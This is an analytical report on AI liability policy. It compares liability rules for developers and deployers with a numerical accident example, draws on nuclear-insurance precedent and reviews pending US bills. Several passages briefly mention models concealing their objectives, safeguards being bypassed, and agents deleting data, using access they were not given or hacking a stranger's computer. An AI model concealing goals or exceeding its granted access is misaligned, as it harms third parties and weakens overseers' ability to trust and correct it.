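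Technical limits make spending a poor guide to safety. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have bypassed them (ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026)). Nolan reports that the company also says it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned with its intentions, because they have become better at concealing their objectives. A developer worried about liability can't buy safeguards that don't exist yet. It can delay a model or restrict who may use it, but those precautions are the least likely to appear in a safety budget.

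Conviction about safety has some formal backing at Anthropic. Its charter requires it to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), although a company the founders control will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that frontier laboratories were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026)). According to *The State of AI*, he considered the safety work there sincere but hard to protect when competitors were advancing. If he is right, conviction raises safety spending only until that spending puts a company too far behind its competitors.

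### Why a before-and-after story is not enough

Suppose the developer in the invented example increases its spending on care from $4 million to $6.1 million after a family sues. The lawsuit has raised its estimate of the chance that it would have to pay for the whole of any accident from one in four to one in two. Its expected liability is now higher but also less certain, because a yes-or-no outcome is most uncertain at even odds. A statute that fixed its share at half would lead to the same spending but remove all doubt about that share. The $2.1 million increase therefore doesn't show whether the developer's liability became more or less certain.

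Deaths, news coverage and hearings accompanied the lawsuits over chatbots, and any of these could have changed the companies' behaviour. Companies that change nothing after a lawsuit seldom announce it, so the known cases probably make lawsuits look more effective than they are.

### How to test for the effect of unclear liability

We found no study that separates the effect of unclear liability on AI developers from the effect of low liability. Researchers could use the EU's revised Product Liability Directive for such a study, because it covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They could first check whether developers rushed to release products before that date. This would show whether the directive worries developers, but not why, because it both clarifies the law and makes claims easier to win.

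To separate the two effects, researchers could give a panel of lawyers in each EU country twenty realistic accidents, before and after the new rules take effect there, and ask what share of each loss the developer would bear. The lawyers' average estimate would measure the level of liability, and their disagreement would measure its clarity. Suppose lawyers in one country used to give answers from 0% to 50% and now all say about 25%. In another, the average rises from 25% to 50% but the lawyers disagree as much as before. If safeguards improve only in the second country, the level of liability matters and its clarity does not. If they improve in the first as well, clarity alone helps. The countries should differ enough for this comparison, since some will probably adopt the rules late and each can decide whether to keep the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered.

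The researchers would also need to measure care without seeing budgets. They could give the same tasks to versions of each product from different dates and count how often an agent asks before deleting data, or uses access it wasn't given. The directive mostly excludes businesses' losses, so business versions of the same products could serve as a comparison group. Developers can vary confirmation steps, age checks and launch dates by country, but they usually can't vary safety training because they tend to sell the same model everywhere. The study would therefore miss much of the care that matters most at the frontier. It would also miss failures too rare to appear in tests.

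Researchers could study deployers by comparing US states, as Currie and MacLeod did with births. In January 2026, California abolished the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, so they could compare hospitals or landlords there with similar ones in states that kept the defence. This would be harder for frontier developers, because they sell nationwide and there are so few of them that a new chief executive at one company could affect the results more than a new law.

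Researchers could get an answer sooner with an experiment that asks managers at AI companies how long they would delay a risky model. The researchers would first tell one group that the company would certainly bear a quarter of any loss, a second that it had a one-in-four chance of bearing all of it, and a third only that lawyers' estimates of its share ranged from nothing to half. The average share is the same in all three cases, so any difference in the answers would come from the uncertainty. But managers may delay a hypothetical model more readily than a real one when a rival's launch is a week away.

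## Which division of liability would best fund frontier safety

Legislators in Congress and the states have already proposed bills without waiting for those studies. Some would put the cost of AI accidents on developers, others on deployers and users, and others on nobody in the industry. The invented example gives a rough way to rank these options, provided it reflects that in real supply chains many deployers could not pay for a large accident and prices often do not reward developers for taking care.

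### One accident under several rules

Suppose once more that an accident costs $1 billion. The developer can pay all of it, but the deployer has only $250 million. Neither firm can see the other's precautions, so there is no pass-through. The total of care and expected harm is lowest, at $28 million, when the developer spends $9 million on care and the deployer spends $4 million.

If only the deployer is liable, it can pay at most a quarter of the loss. It therefore spends 5√¼ − 1, or $1.5 million, on safety and leaves $10 million of expected harm from its own flaws. The developer isn't liable, so it spends nothing and leaves $100 million of expected harm. Safety spending and expected harm total $111.5 million. Putting the loss on the user would usually be worse still, because most users have less money than deployers.

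If only the developer is strictly liable, it spends 9 on safety and leaves 10 in harm. The deployer then spends nothing and leaves 25 in harm, so spending and harm total 44.

Under residual liability, the rule Hay and Spier favoured for users who cannot pay in full, the deployer still stands to lose its $250 million, so it spends 1.5 and leaves 10, as before. The developer bears the other three quarters of the loss, so it spends 10√¾ − 1, or 7.7, and leaves 11.5. These four figures total 30.7.

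Strict joint and several liability can produce the same result. The victim collects full damages from the developer, which then seeks a contribution from the deployer. If the court splits the loss equally, the deployer owes $500 million but has only $250 million, so the developer again bears three quarters of the loss. But if the developer recovers nothing from the deployer, the total returns to 44.

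Negligence looks best in theory. If the standards of care are known to be 9 for the developer and 4 for the deployer, the developer complies. The deployer is indifferent, because complying costs it 4 and ignoring the standard also costs it 4, made up of 1.5 in care and 2.5 in expected damages for its own flaws. The total cost is 28 if the deployer complies and 30.5 if it doesn't.

How well a safe harbour works depends on what the developer must do to qualify. If the developer must spend $9 million on safety and the deployer remains strictly liable, the total is $30.5 million. If the developer can qualify by spending $1 million on documents and basic tests, it will spend no more, and the total is $62.5 million, even generously assuming that this million prevents as much harm as any other.

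| Rule | Developer's care ($m) | Deployer's care ($m) | Total cost ($m) | What victims collect of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer only | 0 | 1.5 | 111.5 | $250 million |
| Developer only, strict | 9 | 0 | 44 | All |
| Negligence, known standards | 9 | 4 or 1.5 | 28 or 30.5 | Nothing if both firms comply |
| Joint and several, equal contributions | 7.7 | 1.5 | 30.7 | All |
| Residual liability | 7.7 | 1.5 | 30.7 | All |
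| Safe harbour, demanding | 9 | 1.5 | 30.5 | $250 million |
| Safe harbour, easy | 1 | 1.5 | 62.5 | $250 million |

A pool shared by frontier firms matters only for losses that would bankrupt a developer, so it would change nothing here, where the developer can pay in full.

Rules that give the developer a strong reason to take care perform much better than rules that don't. The differences among the better rules are so small that a slightly different example could reverse their ranking.

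### What would change the order

Pass-through helps deployer-only liability, the worst rule, the most. If deployers could judge how safe a model is and paid accordingly, the total under that rule would fall from 111.5 to 35.5, but no further, because only the deployer's $250 million would be at stake. If the developer could also see and reward the deployer's precautions, both developer-only and residual liability would reach the ideal 28. With good enough contracts, then, which party the law holds liable matters less than whether someone who can cover the damages has to pay them.

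The good result under negligence depends on well-informed courts. Vagueness about the required care does little damage on its own. If that care could lie anywhere from 0 to 18 for the developer and from 0 to 8 for the deployer, the total is about 30.1, assuming full damages for any shortfall. But if a court can verify only $4 million of what the developer does, because the rest happens inside training runs that outsiders cannot assess, the developer spends 4 and leaves 20, and the total is 33 even with a careful deployer. Residual liability does better in that case because what the developer pays depends on accidents, so no judge has to evaluate its training.

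Both rules work less well when accidents are hard to trace. If victims can trace only half of them, costs are 36.4 under residual liability and 33.9 under clear negligence standards. A known standard keeps the developer's safety investment at 9, but the deployer no longer finds it worthwhile to meet its own standard.

For frontier models, the choice between the two therefore depends on whether the developer's care or the model's role in causing the harm is harder for outsiders to establish. Good logs would do much to establish the model's role, but nothing comparable yet exists for the developer's care, which favours residual liability.

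### Newcomers, open models and courts

| Option | New firms and open models | What a court or agency must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer only | Hard on start-ups that build products; no burden on open-weight developers | Whether the product caused the harm |
| Developer only | Hard on new developers and on open-weight releases | Whether the model or the product built on it caused the harm |
| Negligence for each | Protects careful newcomers | How much care each firm owed and took |
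| Joint and several | Developers may avoid customers with little money | Each firm's contribution |
| Residual liability | The same | What the deployer can pay |
| Shared pool | Established firms may try to keep newcomers out | How risky each firm is |
| Safe harbour | Favours firms that can afford certification | Whether the developer met the conditions |

Under residual liability, the developer must cover any damages a start-up can't pay. A developer could respond by charging start-ups more, asking for proof of insurance, or turning them away, as the implant suppliers did. Insurance can backfire, however, because if the law required the deployer to insure the whole billion, the developer would have no shortfall to cover and would stop spending on safety. Even if the insurer monitored the deployer closely enough to raise its care to 4, the total would be 109.

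That result changes if insurers set premiums according to the model a deployer uses. An insurer with thousands of customers on the same model would see far more accidents than any one customer would, so it could tell that one model deletes databases more often than another. Deployers would then pay more for a safer model because it would lower their premiums, and this would restore the developer's reason to invest in safety. Compulsory insurance for deployers is therefore a good idea only if insurers can compare models or recover their payments from the developer.

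Liability is hardest to divide for open models. Axios points out that when an agent running on an open model in a rented cloud damages another firm, it is even harder than usual to say who should pay. Holding only the deployer liable gives a clear answer but leaves the developer free to publish whatever it likes. Holding the developer liable may stop a release that would benefit society. For example, an open-weight model might be worth $200 million to the people who download it, cause $30 million of expected harm even with good care, and bring its developer $10 million in publicity and new customers. A developer that must pay for the harm will keep the weights private, even though the benefits of release far exceed the harm. A developer that sells access can recover more of the benefit, so it has a weaker case for avoiding liability.

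### The case against making developers pay

In *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, published in The Regulatory Review, Jack Solowey of the libertarian Cato Institute argues against a Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when somebody used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable preventive steps. Applying Calabresi's test, he argues that a brokerage using a general-purpose model has a compliance department and knows which trades it is making. Even a private investor can get legal advice about one planned trade more cheaply than a developer can guard against every possible violation by millions of users.

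He grants that naming one liable party would save on court costs, but argues that plaintiffs and regulators would go after the developer because it is famous and rich. Developers would then regularly pay for violations others committed. He cites the economist Tyler Cowen's view that holding AI providers fully liable for everything their models produce would probably bankrupt them, depriving the public of useful products.

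This argument is persuasive for securities law. But if the example's figures are swapped, so that careless use would cause $100 million of expected harm and model flaws only $25 million, and the deployer can pay in full, making the deployer alone liable costs $44 million, while making the developer alone liable costs $109 million. Many everyday harms, including bad hiring decisions and unsuitable loans, probably fit this pattern.

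Solowey's argument applies poorly to an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while booking a gym class. Andrew did not know of the danger, had no compliance department, and could not retrain Claude. Residual liability also resolves part of the objection, because a solvent brokerage would pay for its own violations and the developer would owe nothing. It doesn't resolve the part about criminals, who seldom have money a court can seize, so a developer would pay for nearly all the harm they do with its model, including some it could not have prevented without making the model much less useful to everyone else.

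A legislature could limit developer liability by type of harm. Developers would be liable for harm caused when a model acts against or beyond its instructions, and for harm from dangerous capabilities that few users should have. Users would be liable when they use a lawful tool unlawfully. Courts would still have to decide cases near the boundary.

### A pool that makes rivals pay for one another

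Rules for dividing a loss between developer and deployer don't help when neither can pay for it. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, all the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. The proposal is based on the US system of state guaranty funds, in which solvent insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer.

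Suppose five equal developers can each pay $250 million of a $1 billion loss. (The proportions are the same for $250 billion companies facing a $1 trillion disaster.) Today each developer spends 4 on care, which leaves 20 of expected harm from its model. It expects to pay 5 of that, and victims bear the other 15. If the developers pooled their liability, the one that caused an accident would pay $250 million, the other four would pay $187.5 million each, and victims would recover the full $1 billion.

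Under the pool, the careless developer still stands to lose $250 million, so it still spends 4 on care if it considers only its own accidents. But its rivals now have a financial stake in how it behaves. Each developer expects to spend 4 on care, 5 on damages for its own accidents and 15 on its share of the others', or 24 in all. If all five raised their spending on care to 9, each would expect a total of 9 + 2.5 + 7.5, or 19, so they would all gain by signing an agreement to do so.

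Developers would also be tempted to break the agreement. One that secretly cut its care back to 4 while the others stayed at 9 would reduce its bill from 19 to 16.5. The agreement therefore needs inspections, and Friedman expects firms to arrange third-party audits and common safety practices. But developers could free ride on inspections too. If an inspection costs $3 million and raises one rival's care from 4 to 9, the other four developers together save $7.5 million, or less than $2 million each. None of them would pay for the inspection alone, though they would all gain by sharing the cost. Five firms can probably arrange that, but fifty might not be able to.

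The pool could do more for safety research because it is the only option that gives a developer a financial reason to make its competitors safer. Suppose a new technique for detecting dangerous behaviour would cut each developer's expected harm by $4 million. Without a pool, the firm that invents it saves $1 million on its own accidents and nothing by giving it away. With a pool, giving it to all four rivals saves the inventor another $3 million, so a technique that costs $3 million to develop becomes worth developing and sharing. Friedman makes this point about alignment tools in general, which are easy to copy and therefore hard to profit from.

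The proposal is weaker on how to set the shares. Friedman wants riskier firms to owe more, and suggests a formula based on a firm's computing power, model size and AI revenue, which all measure how big it is. A developer that spent an extra three months on safety training would owe the same amount, and one that recklessly trained a small model would owe little. To reward care, the formula would need audited measures of care, which is the information courts lack.

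If the pool pays only after the responsible firm has run out of money, no firm has less reason to be careful than before. Friedman worries that waiting that long could destroy a firm on the verge of a safety breakthrough, and considers an earlier trigger. In the example, a pool that took over after the first $100 million would cut the developer's care from 4 to 2.2. Friedman suggests offsetting this drop by treating the pool's money as a loan to the responsible firm.

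Collusion is a more serious danger. Firms that are allowed to agree to delay a dangerous model could use those discussions to hide an agreement to delay a price cut. Friedman thinks genuine safety cooperation would be legal under US competition law, but would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A broad exemption would be risky because members could also justify keeping newcomers out, since a poorly funded start-up really would expose them to losses. An exemption would be safer if it covered only safety practices and a regulator attended the discussions.

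The pool also has a limited amount of money, and an AI disaster could cut the value of every firm in it. Friedman puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. Foreign developers could stay outside the pool. Friedman acknowledges that firms have little reason to fear their share of a liability that courts rarely impose. The pool therefore does not resolve unclear coverage or unclear attribution.

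### How nuclear law combines the options

Nuclear power already combines single-firm liability, compulsory insurance and a pool. Under the international nuclear conventions, the plant operator is strictly liable for an accident, and victims cannot sue the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts. This rule, called channelling, means courts don't have to divide liability among firms and lets a single policy cover the whole risk. US law achieves a similar result by having the operator's insurance cover anyone else who is found liable.

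Each US nuclear plant must carry about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every power reactor in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, or about $16 billion in total. The law caps the industry's liability at that point and leaves the rest to Congress.

In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams inspect and grade plants, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. This is very close to the monitoring Friedman hopes for, and unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the following decade. But a smaller version of the pool, worth $5 million per reactor, had existed since the 1970s without producing anything similar. The accident, stricter regulation and the fear that one more failure would end the industry seem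 to have mattered more than sharing the cost of accidents.

Japan's experience shows the limits of channelling. Its law put unlimited liability for the 2011 Fukushima disaster on the operator, TEPCO, whose insurance covered only a tiny part of the damage. Courts rejected claims against General Electric and the other reactor suppliers. The government kept TEPCO solvent and made the other nuclear utilities contribute, in effect creating a pool. This helped victims but came too late to give those utilities a reason to watch TEPCO before the accident.

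To apply channelling to AI, lawmakers would first have to decide which firm resembles the plant operator. Channelling liability to deployers gives the worst result in the example, even though the deployer runs the product as TEPCO ran the plant. A nuclear operator is a large company with a licence, trained staff and a regulator on site, and it can inspect the reactor it buys. A start-up that rents access to a model has none of these advantages. Channelling liability to the developer would suit frontier risks better, though deployers would then take less care.

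### A minimum standard or a way out of court

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, asked why governments so often regulate a danger and also let victims sue over it. US drug manufacturers, for instance, must test a new drug before the government licenses it, and patients can still sue them afterwards. Economists had mostly treated regulation and liability as alternatives. Shavell had partly explained why governments use both, arguing that each can make up for the other's failures. Liability fails when firms escape lawsuits or cannot pay, and regulation fails because it imposes the same level of care on firms that differ.

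Kolstad and colleagues add that regulation can correct the effects of a vague negligence standard. In their model, a firm doesn't know how much care a court will require. A regulator then sets a publicly known minimum, and courts never accept less. This rules out the most lenient standards a court might have applied, so the firm takes more care even if it already exceeded the minimum.

The developer that thinks courts might require any level of care from 0 to 18, and expects victims to trace only half of its accidents, spends 6.3 on care. If a regulator requires at least 5, the range narrows to between 5 and 18, and the developer raises its care to about 7.5. A minimum of 8.5 would bring it to exactly 9, the best level, and a minimum of 9 would push it slightly too far. This illustrates the paper's most surprising result, that a regulator working alongside negligence law should require somewhat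 less care than is ideal.

The same minimum does harm if the firm was already too careful. When victims trace every accident, the developer spends 9.3 without regulation, and a minimum of 5 would raise its spending to a wasteful 11.1. Kolstad and colleagues therefore recommend the combination where the legal standard is very uncertain, where it seems likely to be lenient, or where the last steps of care are expensive. They gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with great legal uncertainty. Frontier AI fits that description at least as well, though the model assumes that regulators know enough to set a sensible minimum and can always enforce it.

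A modest standard raises care if courts can still require more, but a safe harbour set at the same level lowers it. If a developer that spends 5 is immune from lawsuits, it has no reason to spend more, and its care drops from 6.3 to 5. A demanding safe harbour can still work, and it gives developers the certainty they want. But officials would have to keep the conditions demanding as models improve, and they know far less than the developers do.

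Some proposed safe harbours would require very little of developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers professionals such as doctors and lawyers who use AI for their clients. According to the text on congress.wiki, a developer would be immune from civil liability for the AI's errors if it published documents describing the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses, and kept them up to date. A developer that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct would lose the immunity.

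This puts the loss on the professional, who is often well placed to check an answer and usually carries insurance. The publication requirement also helps, because deployer liability fails mainly when customers can't see how safe a model is. If the published documents let a hospital compare error rates, it could pay more for the model with fewer errors. The documents would help much less with failures too rare to show up in testing.

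Illinois's SB 3444, as introduced in 2026 with OpenAI's support, would protect a frontier developer from liability for an event that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply if the developer had not caused the event intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. The accident in the running example would be just large enough to qualify. California already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, so the bill would reward them for something they mostly do anyway. It would also remove liability for the losses that pressure from customers and concern for reputation do least to prevent.

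The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given a developer a defence in many injury and property cases if a private body approved by the state had certified its model. Such bodies could update their requirements faster than a legislature could. But because they would compete for developers' business, they would have an incentive to be lenient.

A federal law could override such state schemes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) also proposes a three-year "national learning period", combined with transparency rules and a larger role for the common law.

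### The bills in Congress

None of the main federal liability bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

| Proposal | Closest option | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Negligence for developers, recklessness for operators; hacking only | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developer liability to third parties | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |
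| AI LEAD Act | Mostly developer liability, with the deployer as a back-up | Introduced in 2025 |
| RISE Act | Safe harbour for professional uses | Introduced in June 2025 |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Regulation, possibly with negligence | No published text by mid-September 2026 |

The AI Agent Accountability Act responds to the break-ins of 2026. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make the developers of agents and the operators who run them liable for hacking under civil and criminal law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives more of the terms. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards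 in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage.

A "should have known" standard would close much of the gap left by the current intent requirement. Andrew would probably escape liability because he did not know what his agent would do, and the case against Anthropic would depend on its safeguards. So the bill makes coverage much clearer but leaves the standard of care as vague as before. Its criminal penalties could also influence a company that is too poor to fear damages. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, and they could not shift that penalty to victims through the company's bankruptcy.

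Trahan's draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from the developers' agents (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It focuses on people with no contract, the group that the market protects least. Targeted News Service carried her announcement of it as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day.

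The most detailed federal text is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, sponsored by Democrat Dick Durbin and Hawley. One of its findings is that "unpredictable allocations of liability jeopardize public safety", though the bill offers no evidence for this. It would let people and businesses sue in federal court for injury, property damage and financial loss, so PocketOS would have a claim. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises, and strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect. To prove that a design was defective, the victim would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed.

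A deployer would share the developer's liability only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss it from the case once a solvent developer was present. This resembles the developer-only row of the table, where deployers are careless, although deployers could still be liable under state negligence law. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer takes its place, which is the reverse of residual liability. This adds little when the deployer is poor, but it would matter for a large US company that runs a foreign open-weight model, because the company would have to consider the model's flaws as if it had developed the model itself.

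The bill also closely fits Kolstad and colleagues' recommendation. It treats a system that breaks a safety rule as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. A court may consider compliance but need not accept it as a defence.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for a defective frontier model. Courts would set each firm's contribution based on what it caused, what it knew and how close it was to the harm. Firms could not promise to cover a developer's liability under the Act, so developers could not pass the cost on to start-ups. The developer of an open-weight model would stay liable for routine fine-tuning and for any change it should have known people could make once the model was published, which presumably includes strangers removing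 its safeguards.

That would be a strong incentive for safety in future releases. But the bill also covers new harm from models released before it took effect, and a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. For those models, the liability would compensate victims without improving safety.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some unsafe models, and the law would override state AI laws. The duty is regulation if only the government can enforce it, but negligence law with a federal standard if victims can sue over a breach. Another discussion draft from March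 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would put a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) says they plan bills on independent testing and may clarify when AI companies are liable. Doing both would combine regulation with liability, an approach that the advocacy group ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) urged lawmakers to explore for AI agents. The president, who has preferred lawsuits to new rules, could still veto the bills.

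### Safety, lawyers and paperwork

Damages go to victims and legal fees go to lawyers, so liability funds safety only through what firms spend to avoid paying. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes the American Association for Justice among the bill's supporters. The association represents trial lawyers, who would earn fees from such cases. Legal costs are a waste, but they don't necessarily weaken prevention, because a developer that avoids an accident also avoids the legal costs that would follow. These costs do the most damage when a firm has to pay them no matter how careful it was, as DuPont did.

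Paperwork is more likely to displace safety work under some liability rules than under others. In the example with a vague negligence standard, slightly more than half of what a developer gains from extra care comes from a better chance of winning in court. If a well-written safety policy impresses a jury as much as safety training does, the developer could get that part of the gain from documents alone. A safe harbour based on publication makes this problem worse. Under strict or residual liability, a well-written policy saves the developer money only if it prevents an accident.

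Records help victims trace harm. The Future of Life Institute's bill would require developers to keep logs, test results and incident reports for six years, and would let a court presume that any missing records would have counted against the developer. In the example, raising the share of accidents that victims can trace from half to all of them cuts the total cost under residual liability from $36.4 million to $30.7 million. If those figures are annual, it would be worth spending up to $5.7 million a year on storage and staff to achieve this.

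Developers can also save money by disclaiming liability or withdrawing products. The AI LEAD Act would void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, and any of the better rules would need a similar clause. Withdrawal is harder to prevent and sometimes desirable. Developers would most likely stop serving poor customers, supporting medical uses or releasing open-weight models. The risk of withdrawal is greatest under strict and residual liability, because even a careful developer can be held liable. A legislature worried about losing useful products could limit residual liability to severe harm to third parties, where developers' other reasons for care are weakest, and leave everyday mistakes to negligence law and contracts.
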